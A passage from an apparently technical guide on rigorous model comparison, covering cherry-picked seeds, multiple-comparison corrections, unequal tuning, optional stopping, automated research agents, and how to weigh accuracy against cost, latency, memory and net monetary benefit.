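The corrected test is so cautious that it misses most real differences. Eve and colleagues could measure this because they had far more data than their small experiments needed. They trained three image classifiers on small samples of tissue scans, using 50 paired seeds at each of five sample sizes. Both classifiers in a pair used identical splits and were scored on 244,912 other scans. An ordinary paired t-test across the 50 seeds found a difference in 14 of 15 comparisons. They then applied the corrected test to each seed's own 20 splits,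 as a researcher with only that small dataset would have to. In nine of the 14 comparisons, it found the difference in none of the 50 repetitions, and its highest detection rate was about 30%.

More splits didn't help, because the term n_test/n_train doesn't shrink as splits are added. The average over splits was still a good guide to which classifier was better. At the two largest sample sizes, averaging over 20 splits ranked the worst classifier last every time. A developer who has to choose can therefore follow the average, but cannot call the result statistically significant. Someone with plenty of data can avoid the problem by drawing separate training samples.

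### Picking the best seeds

Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, show how easily a method can appear to beat itself when a researcher selects the best runs. Differentially private training adds random noise to every update so that the finished model reveals little about any single training example, and a smaller privacy budget means more noise. They fine-tuned one image classifier with 500 seeds at each of several budgets. To simulate a dishonest researcher, they drew ten of the runs at random and kept the best three as the "new method", then drew three more at random as the "baseline". They repeated this 1,000 times per budget and counted how often the new method won under two rules. Under the first, a common rule of thumb, the new method wins if its mean minus one standard deviation is above the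 baseline's mean plus one standard deviation. The second is a paired t-test at the 0.05 level.

| Privacy budget | Standard deviation between runs (points) | False wins, rule of thumb | False wins, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.02 | 345 | 141 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 357 | 153 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 382 | 174 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 397 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 402 | 191 |

Bao and Bindschaedler compare these counts with the 50 that a 5% error rate would produce. For the t-test, the fair comparison is closer to 25, because only half of a two-sided test's false positives are wins. Picking three runs out of ten therefore multiplied the false wins by six to eight.

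Reporting only a model's best runs can make it look better than an equally good baseline, and reporting more runs doesn't prevent this. If the scores are normally distributed, the best 3 of 10 runs average about 1.07 standard deviations above the true mean. A paired t-test on three pairs detects a gap of that size only about 16% of the time, mostly because it has so little power with three pairs. If the researcher instead kept the best 10 of 33 runs and compared them with 10 random baseline runs, the test would find a significant improvement about 80% of the time.

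Bao and Bindschaedler attribute the rise in false wins down the table to the extra randomness. But the gain from picking the best runs and the difference the test requires both grow with the noise, so if scores were normally distributed, the rate of false wins should be the same at every privacy budget. Without privacy, though, the scores were far from normally distributed, and the best of the 500 runs beat the average by only 0.01 points. The size of the false gain certainly grows with the noise. Picking the best three runs out of ten adds about 0.05 points at a budget of 8, where the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 0.25 points at a budget of 0.5, where it is 0.23. In the running example, where the standard deviation is about 0.4, it would add 0.43 points, and picking only the best run would add 0.62, more than the 0.5-point margin.

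Choosing the best of several runs is legitimate when the aim is to deploy a model. The developer can train B ten times and install the run or checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that scores best on validation data. The test data must play no part in the choice, or the reported score will be too high. If the developer also wants to claim that B's method is better than A's, A needs the same ten attempts and the same selection rule. Eve and colleagues treat selection as part of the method in this way, so they compare two complete procedures. Private training is an exception even for deployment, because its privacy guarantee depends on the noise being random. Choosing a seed by a criterion that an attacker could know or repeat breaks the guarantee.

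Comparing only the best runs can also reverse a ranking. In the random-reward experiment by Mao and colleagues, one condition's best run reached 80%, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. When the same model trained on a different set of recorded answers, the best of its 16 runs reached 57%, but the average gain was 13.7 points. Best runs can hide a failure as well. On a collection of medical articles, the extra training stage used by Boytsov and colleagues lowered their large model's average ranking score from 0.82 to 0.70, while the best seeds' scores were nearly equal, both rounding to 0.83. Boytsov and colleagues report both the averages and the best scores, but the best scores alone would have hidden that the recipe failed in one run of three.

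The usual signs that researchers selected favorable seeds are a "best of n" column or unexplained seeds such as 7, 42 and 1337. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of seeds beforehand and reporting every run.

### Trying many variants and reporting one

A developer tries 20 changes to A, none of which does anything. If each test has a 5% chance of a false win and the tests are independent, the chance that none of them wins is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At least one useless change therefore wins 64% of the time. (With two-sided tests at the 0.05 level, half of the false positives are losses, and the figure for wins alone is 40%.)

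The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 variants, a p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less even if the tests are not independent. They usually aren't, because all 20 variants are compared with the same runs of A, and an unlucky set of A runs makes every variant look better.

The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real gains. The developer sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, never letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. Here are four variants:

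| Variant | p | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 1 | 0.300 |

Bonferroni accepts one variant and Holm accepts three. Holm still limits the chance of accepting any useless variant because, when it reaches the first one, all the others come later in the list, so the multiplier is at least the number of useless variants.

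With either correction, a comparison needs enough runs to reach significance. A two-sided sign-flip test on eight pairs of runs cannot give a p-value below 0.008, which becomes 0.16 after correcting for 20 tests. At least ten pairs are needed for the corrected p-value to fall below 0.05.

Neither correction fixes the inflated estimate of the winner's gain. The best of 20 useless variants shows an average gain of 1.87 standard errors. With eight well-paired runs per variant, that is about 0.11 points. With a single run of each variant, compared with a well-measured average for A, it is 0.75 points, which would exceed the margin. The simplest remedy is to use the 20 comparisons only to choose a winner, then train it and A again with new seeds and test once. That test needs no correction, and the average gain in the new runs is not inflated.

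Corrections for multiple comparisons depend on an honest count of the comparisons made, which readers rarely get. Fuchs and Kreiss compare 20 methods, which makes 190 possible pairings, and warn that a few differences will look significant by chance. When researchers try 20 versions of a method and describe only one, readers get no such warning, although a method with several unexplained components is often the result of a long search.

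### Tuning the candidate harder than the baseline

Hyperparameter tuning can produce a reliable gain that has nothing to do with the new idea. Fuchs and Kreiss found that with 12,800 buyers in the training data, the S-Learner and the X-Learner score almost the same at their software's default settings, 0.670 and 0.673 on a scale where perfect knowledge earns about 0.83. After tuning, the S-Learner scores 0.761. Comparing a tuned S-Learner with a default X-Learner would show a gain of 0.09, and running more seeds would only lower the p-value.

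While checking another group's method for private fine-tuning, Bao and Bindschaedler accidentally set a record of 97.34% accuracy. They used the ordinary baseline method with a strong model and some tuning, and they argue that the result is not a meaningful improvement.

The remedy is to give both models the same search on the same validation data and to report its size. However, equal numbers of trials can take very different amounts of compute. Fuchs and Kreiss gave each tuned method 100 trials per dataset, but across their synthetic datasets this took 1.3 hours for one method and 47 for another. Equal trials are fair for comparing methods once tuned, but equal compute is fair when the developer is limited by budget. The usual signs that neither trials nor compute were matched are baseline scores copied from an older paper or a baseline left at default settings.

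### Stopping when the p-value dips

Suppose the developer trains a few pairs of runs, checks the p-value, and adds more pairs until it falls below 0.05. Each check is another chance for a false win. If A and B are equally good and the noise level is known, checking at equal intervals raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 14% with five checks, 19% with ten, and 25% with 20. With no limit on the number of pairs, the p-value is certain to fall below 0.05 eventually.

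Adding seeds until the difference becomes significant can produce a false improvement. In a log, this appears as seeds added in small batches, ending just after a significant result. In a paper, it may appear as unequal seed counts, such as seven for one comparison and twelve for another. Giving up early on a weak candidate cannot create a false improvement.

The developer can fix the number of runs beforehand, or plan the checks and use a stricter threshold at each one. With five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of language models' explanations of themselves, fixed its number of test items in advance. Its power calculation gave 154 usable items. Because one item in eight had been unusable in development, the plan raised the figure to 176, then rounded it up to 200 before anyone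 opened the test data. The plan also fixed the seeds and ruled out any analysis it did not list.

### Research agents that try hundreds of variants

Automated research agents, which are language models that write code, launch training runs and decide what to try next, make all of these errors easier to make. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on one track of the speedrun. Entrants on that track may change only the training algorithm and related settings, and they try to reach a target loss in the fewest steps. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

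The track accepts a result only if it clears a statistical noise floor. This rule is meant to stop people from winning with lucky seeds, and its effect is visible in the agents' logs. One agent dismissed rerunning a borderline setting with new seeds as a lottery, and soon afterwards noted that the noise floor had blocked that setting. Another log lists candidate records backed by 8 and 31 runs.

Testing many variants can produce a false improvement even under a strict threshold. If an agent tested 300 useless variants at p < 0.01, the level that Parameter Golf required, there would be a 95% chance that at least one passed. The threshold protects against this only when the runs used to confirm a record are separate from the runs used to find it.

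Some of the changes the agents had accepted were harmful. Prime Intellect had them remove the components of their best recipes one at a time, and the most thorough round saved about 20 steps. These pruning rounds took only about 5% of the runs, a small share for a check that catches false improvements after the fact. The agents also made the opposite tuning error. They sometimes tested a new training algorithm without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have dropped ideas that would have worked.

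Agents often judge an idea by the score of one program that implements it, so selecting on that score can make the idea look better than it is. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 31 classification tasks by comparing the selected programs with fresh programs written from the same descriptions. The selected programs scored 0.38 points higher in one setting (interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 higher in another (0.05 to 1.12). This difference comes from the particular program rather than the idea, just as a lucky run's score comes from its seed. The evidence is not strong. In an analysis of one setting that accounted for whether programs followed their descriptions, the difference fell from 0.33 to 0.01 when a single task was left out.

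Comparisons between agents have the same weaknesses as comparisons between recipes. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models and ranks each model by its best validated result. Kimi K3 finished well ahead of Sonnet 5, with 2,930 steps to Sonnet 5's 3,105, but its run lasted 3.6 days and Sonnet 5's lasted 2.0. After 24 hours, Sonnet 5 was ahead, with 3,120 steps to Kimi K3's 3,125. Prime Intellect also compares the models at equal budgets, which is a better guide to their relative strength as researchers.

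If an agent scores thousands of variants on the same validation text, it will tend to keep those that happen to suit that text, and retraining them with new seeds will not remove this advantage. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) therefore argues that the score an agent optimises should guide the search, while separate, protected validation is used to decide what counts as a discovery. For the developer comparing A and B, this means holding back test items that the search never touches and scoring the final candidate on them once.

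## Weighing accuracy against cost, latency and memory

So far, the only running cost in the comparison has been the extra $0.0005 that B costs per request. In practice, the developer has to measure that cost, along with any extra time or memory B needs. The developer then needs a way to combine these measurements.

### Cost per request

Companies that sell access to language models bill by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives the usual formula:

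cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

List prices alone don't determine what a model costs to run, because models use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, therefore divides the total cost of running its test suite by the number of tasks. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, cites work by Chen and colleagues in which list prices put models in the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons. Comparing only token counts can also mislead. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that Google's 3.5 Flash-Lite used a third fewer output tokens per task than its predecessor, but its higher token prices raised the cost per task from $0.04 to $0.09.

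Discounts for repeated text complicate the measurement of cost. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) resends its growing history to the provider at each step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compares thirteen agent configurations whose average cost per run ranges from $0.22 to $65.91. Billing every input token at full price would multiply those costs by 3.2 to 9.5, depending on the model. Costs from an agent benchmark are therefore a poor estimate for a company whose requests share little text.

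Mean cost per call is the figure to use, because the total bill is the sum of the costs of all calls and a few long answers can make up much of it. Moon gave Claude Fable 5 thirty contest mathematics problems, one call each. The median cost was $0.10 and the mean was $0.22, because one call cost $1.99, nearly a third of the total. Thirty calls are too few to estimate the mean of such skewed costs well, and Moon's 95% interval runs from $0.11 to $0.37.

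A company that runs the model on its own hardware can calculate the cost per request by dividing the hourly hardware cost by the number of requests handled in that hour. A processor that costs $2 an hour and can handle 2,000 requests an hour costs $0.001 per request at full capacity, but $0.002 if demand fills only half that capacity.

### Cost per solved task

When a failed task can be tried again, the cost of a solved task matters more than the cost of an attempt. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer as

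cost of one attempt / probability of success

since a model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The formula assumes that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, independent of earlier failures. Erol and colleagues apply it to one problem at a time, where that is plausible. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object to the step from a model's overall accuracy to its chance on a repeated question. A model with 90% accuracy may fail the same hard question every time.

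*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that retries can cost more per solved task when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. One attempt per task solves 50% of them, at a cost of 2c per solved task, where c is the cost of an attempt. Nine in ten of the failed tasks are hard, so a second attempt at the failures raises the share solved only to 59% and raises the cost per solved task to 2.54c. If every task had a 50% chance instead, the second attempt would raise the share solved to 75%, and the cost per solved task would stay at 2c.

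Huang then calculated the effect from recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent that had attempted each of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Spending per task | Cost per solved task | Cost per extra solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $1.13 | $6.96 |
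| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $1.32 | $10.14 |

If a solved task is worth $5, the developer should allow two attempts. Each additional task solved by a third attempt costs $6.96, even though the average cost is only $1.13.

These figures assume a reliable check on each answer, so that the agent retries only after a real failure. In a benchmark, the hidden tests provide this check for free. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling such results "oracle-assisted", because a company using the agent must also pay for deciding when to retry. It also counts the tokens used by every component of the system, including those that plan, criticise and summarise.

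A company that needs the same task to succeed every time should compare models on cost per task that succeeds in every trial, which is stricter than cost per successful attempt. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran eighteen models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but ranked third on cost per task that succeeded in all 20 trials. GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth on the first measure and second on the stricter one.

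The cost per extra success is also noisy. On the 75 medical tasks of *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 38 for $136 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 43 for $354, so each extra success cost about $44. But five extra successes are weak evidence that Opus is better. Even if Opus solved every task that Sonnet did plus five more, a two-sided test on those five would give a p-value of 0.06.

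### Latency as a distribution

Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the answer. Users notice slow answers, which an average hides. The usual summary is therefore the median and the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish. To find the 99th percentile, the developer sorts N measured times from shortest to longest and takes the one at position 0.99N, rounded up.

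The 99th percentile is unreliable when there are few measurements. For 30 requests, it is just the slowest one. Moon decided in advance to report it only with at least 100 different test problems, so left it out of a study with 30. Even 100 independent requests are too few for most purposes, because their measured 99th percentile is below the true one about 74% of the time. The developer would need 299 requests in a row under a time limit to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all requests exceed that limit.

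A latency figure also needs a stated load, meaning the rate at which requests arrive. The table illustrates this with the simplest queueing model, in which one machine handles one request at a time, requests arrive at random, and handling times vary around their average. It compares two machine-learning models that take an average of 0.5 and 0.6 seconds per request.

| Requests per second | 0.5-second model: median / 99th percentile | 0.6-second model: median / 99th percentile |
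|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 s / 4.6 s | 1.0 s / 6.9 s |
| 1.6 | 1.7 s / 11.5 s | 10.4 s / 69 s |
| 1.8 | 3.5 s / 23 s | The queue grows without limit |

At 1.6 requests per second, a model that takes 20% longer per request makes users wait six times as long, because it keeps the machine busy 96% of the time instead of 80%. Real servers handle many requests together, so the numbers will differ, but waiting times still rise steeply as a server nears capacity. The developer should test A and B at the request rate the company expects in its busiest hour.

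Latency and throughput (work done per second) depend on the hardware and serving software as well as the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured companies that host published models and found that both varied widely, even at similar prices. Latency measured on one host is therefore a poor predictor of latency on another.

### Peak memory

A model that runs out of memory fails, so the relevant figure is peak memory use. In a language model, the weights and the attention cache take up most of that memory.

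A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of weights times the size of each. Eight billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each need 16 GB. Rounding them to 4 bits each, called quantisation, cuts that to 4 GB, plus a little for the scaling factors used in the rounding.

The attention cache holds results that the model would otherwise have to recompute for every new token. For each token so far, every layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each of its key-value heads. With 32 layers, 8 heads of width 128, 16-bit values and a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the cache needs

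2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,073,741,824 bytes

which is exactly 1 GiB, or about 1.07 GB. Every sequence that the machine handles at the same time needs its own.

Suppose the machine has 24 GB, of which software and temporary results take up 2 GB. 16-bit weights leave 6 GB for caches, enough for five full-length sequences, while 4-bit weights leave 18 GB, enough for sixteen. Quantisation may therefore save more money by letting one machine serve more users than by letting the company rent a smaller machine. It also changes the model's answers, so the developer has to score the quantised version as a separate candidate.

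The sum is good enough for planning. To confirm it, the developer should record peak memory use while the machine handles its largest expected number of requests at their maximum length. A test with short prompts will underestimate the peak, because the cache grows with every token.

### Why size and operation counts do not stand in for speed

Research papers often report the number of weights or arithmetic operations instead of running time, because both are easy to count and don't depend on the machine, but neither predicts speed well.

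On a processor that can do 100 trillion operations per second and read 1,000 GB of memory per second, the same 8-billion-weight model needs about 16 billion operations to produce one token, which take 0.16 milliseconds. But the processor also has to read all the weights, which takes 16 milliseconds at 16 bits per weight, a hundred times as long. At 4 bits, reading takes 4 milliseconds, so the model's speed for a single user could rise fourfold with no change in the number of weights or operations. When the processor serves several users at once, they share each reading of the weights, so computing time grows relative to reading time.

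Counts can mislead in other ways:

- Some operations can run in parallel and others have to wait for each other, as *The Framework Tax* (2023) points out. The software that runs the model adds delays of its own.
- A model can reuse the same weights in several layers, which cuts the number of weights but not the work. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) notes that such a model saves memory in use but needs as much as ever for intermediate results during training.
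- A mixture-of-experts model stores many weights but uses only some of them for each token. Even the number in use doesn't settle the price, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found models with similar active sizes at different prices.

*FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) cites measurements on image classifiers in which operation counts clearly correlated with energy use among models of one architecture but hardly at all across architectures. A developer choosing between two sizes of one network can therefore use the count for a first guess at their relative energy use.

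*The Efficiency Misnomer* warns that measured speed depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written, which is a good reason for researchers to report operation counts as well as times. That dependence is less of a problem for a company, which wants to know how fast the model runs on its own machines. As *Cheaply Evaluating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer APIs* (2023) argues, you can't determine from an operation count whether a model will answer within 100 milliseconds.

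### Hard limits

Suppose the developer has five candidates: A, B, the small model made by compressing B, and two others, C and D. The company requires a 99th-percentile latency of at most 2 seconds and has 24 GB of memory.

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per request | 99th-percentile latency | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.25% | $0.0010 | 1.2 s | 12 GB |
| B | 91.55% | $0.0015 | 1.6 s | 18 GB |
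| Small B | 91.20% | $0.0008 | 0.9 s | 6 GB |
| C | 91.10% | $0.0012 | 1.4 s | 14 GB |
| D | 92.40% | $0.0018 | 2.6 s | 22 GB |

D clearly breaks the latency limit, so the developer drops it. A borderline model needs a statistical check. If 95 of 10,000 independent requests take more than 2 seconds, the measured 99th percentile is under the limit, but the true one could easily be over it. The developer can be 95% confident that the true percentile is under the limit only if no more than about 83 of the requests are slow. Slow requests also tend to come in bursts, so the test should cover several days.

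A minimum accuracy works the same way. A's eight runs average 91.25%, but the 90% interval for that average starts at 90.98%, so A doesn't reliably meet a limit of 91%. Two of the eight runs scored below 91%. If the limit applies to the one model the company installs, the developer should test that model instead of relying on the average.

Developers should also ask where a limit came from. Over 10 million requests, D makes 115,000 fewer errors than A, which is worth $11,500, and costs $8,000 more to run. Its net gain over A would therefore be $3,500, the largest of any candidate in the table. A 2-second limit set by a contract rules D out, but if somebody just picked a round number, the limit is costing the company money and it would be better to put a price on the delay. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that fixed budgets for cost and latency are a habit carried over from the IT industry.

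### Models that another model beats on every count

A is more accurate, cheaper, faster and smaller than C, so there is no reason to choose C, however much errors matter. The candidates that remain after ruling out those like C form the Pareto frontier, where improving on one measure means getting worse on another.

C's accuracy is only 0.15 points below A's, and noise could account for some of that gap, but this doesn't change the decision. C costs $0.0002 more than A, so it would have to be 0.2 points more accurate than A to justify the extra cost. That is 0.35 points above its measured accuracy, or about six standard errors if the standard error is 0.057 points, as it was for B.

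This step removes most candidates in practice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks and found that, on average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of accuracy and cost. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one benchmark. New releases often push older models off the frontier. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the overall score of 3.5 Flash, took 1.3 minutes per task instead of 2.7, and cost $0.50 instead of $0.59. But it scored 3 points lower on one difficult exam in the test suite, so someone with similar questions might have a reason to keep the older model.

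Which models are on the frontier depends on how the developer measures cost. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for accuracy and dollar cost in one benchmark, and on the frontier for accuracy and token use in three. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Sonnet 5.5 joins the frontier if providers bill repeated text in full.

The frontier must also include every quantity that has a limit, unless the developer applies the limits first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* draws the frontier for accuracy and cost, then applies a latency limit, which can leave no model to choose. Suppose one model is 93% accurate, costs $0.002 and takes 3 seconds, and another is 92% accurate, costs $0.003 and takes 1 second. The second model is not on the frontier because it is less accurate and costs more. A 2-second limit then rules out the first, although the second would have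 met it.

#### Settings as candidates

Many language models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write before answering, so each level is a separate candidate in a comparison. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at several levels. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, moving GPT-5.6-sol up one level, from high to extra high, solved five tasks that it had failed at the lower level but failed eight that it had solved. These losses don't show that more effort did harm, because each agent task ran only once per level. In a repeated experiment, they found that such reversals occur about as often as chance would produce.

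One proposed method starts at the lowest level and moves up only after a check finds a failure. It matched or beat the top level's success rate for all models and benchmarks, and cost less for most of the proprietary models. Like any retry, it needs a reliable checker.

Artificial Analysis provides a recent comparison in which one candidate nearly beats two others outright. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) scores the three on an index of coding tasks:

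| Model | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 58 | $15.47 |

Neon's one-point lead is too small to mean much by itself, but Neon costs less, so a buyer doesn't need it to be better. If the index were the percentage of tasks solved and a solved task were worth $115, Opus would have to solve five more tasks in every hundred than Neon to justify costing $5.75 more per task. Neon ran in Google's coding tool and the Claude models ran in Anthropic's, so the comparison is between whole products.

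Prices can also change faster than scores. On the company's general index, Neon cost $6.44 per task and the slightly weaker Gemini 4 Carbon cost $7.76 at its standard price. Google sold Carbon at half price until 30 November, which made it cheaper than Neon.

### Net benefit per run

A, B and Small B remain. Each is best at something, so the developer has to put accuracy and cost in the same unit. Health economists call the result net monetary benefit, and *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* defines it as the effect times the value of a unit of effect, minus the cost. For a model, per request:

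net benefit = v × accuracy − running cost

where v is the value of a correct answer over a wrong one, here $0.10. The developer calculates this for every training run. These are the results for the eight pairs of A and B, in dollars per 1,000 requests:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.0 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 90.25 |
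| B | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 90.05 |
| B − A | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.20 |

B was more accurate in every pair, but it never had the higher net benefit. The standard error of the mean difference in net benefit is $0.057, so *t* is −3.5, the same as in the earlier test against a margin of 0.5 points. Over 10 million requests, B avoids $3,000 of errors but costs $5,000 more, a net loss of $2,000 with a 90% interval of about $900 to $3,100. Including the noise from a test set of 200,000 items widens the interval to about $700 to $3,300.

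Small B makes 5,000 more errors than A, which cost the company $500, but it saves $2,000. The net gain is $1,500, with an interval of about $400 to $2,600, which makes Small B the best of the three.

With fixed prices, testing net benefit adds nothing to testing against the margin. It becomes useful when cost varies from run to run, for example because B writes out its reasoning and some training runs produce models that write more than others. Suppose B's extra cost still averages $0.50 per 1,000 requests, but is $0.60 for the runs that gained 0.5 points and $0.40 for those that gained 0.1, with the others in between. The higher cost then offsets part of the value of the larger accuracy gains, and the interval for the loss narrows to about $1,500 to $2,500. If the least accurate runs were the most expensive, the interval would widen to about $400 to $3,600. A test that treats cost as a constant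 gives the same interval in both cases.

The cost of a correct answer, which is cost divided by accuracy, can't replace net benefit. It is about $0.0011 for A and $0.0016 for B, so it favours A even if every error costs a dollar, in which case B would earn the company $25,000 more. Erol and colleagues found that techniques such as taking a majority vote over several answers rarely justify their cost. Their measure makes that result likely, because a vote over three answers triples the cost, and accuracy can't triple if it is already above a third. The same vote may be well worth paying for where errors are expensive. They do account for some of the value of a correct answer by using the price of a human expert as an upper limit on its cost.

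### When the value of an error is uncertain

The developer measured accuracy and cost but guessed v, so it helps to repeat the calculation over the range of plausible values of v. The last column assumes that B is slower than A and that the delay loses the company $2,000 of business.

| Value of an error | B's net benefit over 10 million requests (90% interval) | If slower answers also lose $2,000 |
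|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | −$3,500 (−$4,000 to −$3,000) | −$5,500 |
| $0.10 | −$2,000 (−$3,100 to −$900) | −$4,000 |
| $0.20 | $1,000 (−$1,100 to $3,100) | −$1,000 |
| $0.50 | $10,000 ($4,600 to $15,400) | $8,000 |

B breaks even with A when an error costs about $0.17, or $0.23 if the delay loses business. Zellinger and Thomson recommend tables like this and point out that the best model often stays the same over a wide range of prices. When the best model changes, the developer can use the average of the plausible values of v, because net benefit rises linearly with v. If v is equally likely to be $0.05 or $0.25, its average is $0.15 and B is expected to lose $500, so the developer should keep A. Finding out v first would be worth up to $1,250, because there is a 50% chance that v is $0.25 and B earns $2,500.

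The intervals in the table widen as errors become more expensive, because noise in the accuracy score is multiplied by v. Moon's experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 shows this in real data. It compared requests that set effort to high with requests that omitted the setting, using 30 problems and five calls each. With high effort, each call cost $0.0103 more (interval $0.0020 to $0.0197) and accuracy was 1.3 points higher (interval −2.7 to 4.7). At $0.10 an error, the extra accuracy is worth about a tenth of a cent per call, and less than half a cent even at the top of its interval, so the setting probably isn't worth paying for. At $10 an error, the accuracy difference is worth between −$0.27 and $0.47 per call, so the results don't show whether the setting is worth its cost.

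The provider's documentation listed high effort as the default, so the two kinds of request should have behaved alike. The cost difference may come from something other than the setting. The high-effort call always came first in the queue, and a few very long answers strongly influenced the averages.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that companies automating skilled work should usually pick the most powerful model, because running it costs far less than mistakes do. They estimate that an error in a medical diagnosis costs about $333 in malpractice payments, based on an average payout of about $500,000 and rough figures for how often errors lead to lawsuits. On difficult mathematics questions, they found that models which reason at length were worth their higher price once an error cost more than a small amount, which the paper gives as $0.20 in one part and $0.01 in another.

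That advice assumes that the powerful model makes far fewer mistakes, but B does not make far fewer. Running costs are also no longer negligible for agents. Zellinger and Thomson were considering costs of $0.01 to $0.10 per question, while the coding agents above cost $7 to $15 per task.

#### Putting a price on delay

Zellinger and Thomson subtract the cost of latency, at a set price per second, along with the running cost. When a person waits for each answer, that price is their wage. If B takes 0.3 seconds longer and a clerk paid $18 an hour is waiting, the delay costs $0.0015 per request. Over 10 million requests, that comes to $15,000, three times B's extra running cost. If the requests run overnight with no one waiting, the delay costs nothing.

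Some website visitors leave when a response is slow, so the cost of delay isn't a fixed amount per second. If B's delay makes one visitor in a hundred give up, and a lost request costs $0.02 in profit, the loss is the $2,000 in the table. To estimate the loss, the developer needs to know what share of visitors leave at each waiting time and average it over the latency distribution. If people put up with 2 seconds and leave after 5, a model with a low median latency but a long tail can lose more of them than a model that always takes 2 seconds. Measuring how many leave requires a live experiment.

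### Whether a choice should wait for significance

Now suppose that B costs no more than A, and that the developer has only the unpaired analysis, with a gain of 0.30 points and a p-value of 0.18. Many teams would keep A because the gain is not statistically significant.

Health economists have argued against this habit for decades. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that the choice between treatments should follow expected net benefit, whatever the p-value. Doctors have to use one treatment or the other, so refusing to switch is also a decision. On the developer's evidence, keeping A means giving up an expected $3,000 in avoided errors over 10 million requests. Insisting on a 95% probability that B is better makes sense only if adopting a worse model would be 19 times as bad as missing a better one. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?*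 (2020) calls Claxton's paper notorious, but the rule is now ordinary in the field.

A false positive does no harm only if the two treatments cost the same. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* omits this condition, arguing that if two treatments are really the same, it doesn't matter which one people get. At the original prices, adopting a B that was no better than A would waste $5,000. The rule still holds, because net benefit already includes the cost.

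*Decision curve analysis* applies the argument to models that predict disease. Requiring a significant improvement in net benefit could mean running studies with millions of patients, while doctors go on using the worse model. The paper gives the example of a statistician with limited data on two bus routes, who should take the one that looks faster. Uncertainty about which is faster matters only for deciding whether to collect more times for later trips.

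That seems right to the extent that the choice is like catching a bus, but replacing a model may differ in three ways.

#### Switching costs

Replacing a model can cost a company a lot. Suppose model B is equally likely to earn $12,000 more or $6,000 less than model A over a year, so its expected benefit is $3,000. A further test would show which is true, but it costs $500 and takes a month.

| Plan | Expected benefit if switching is free | If adopting B costs $2,000 |
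|---|---|---|
| Adopt B and do no more tests | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Adopt B and test it during the first month | $5,250 | $3,250 |
| Keep A for a month and test B | $5,000 | $4,000 |

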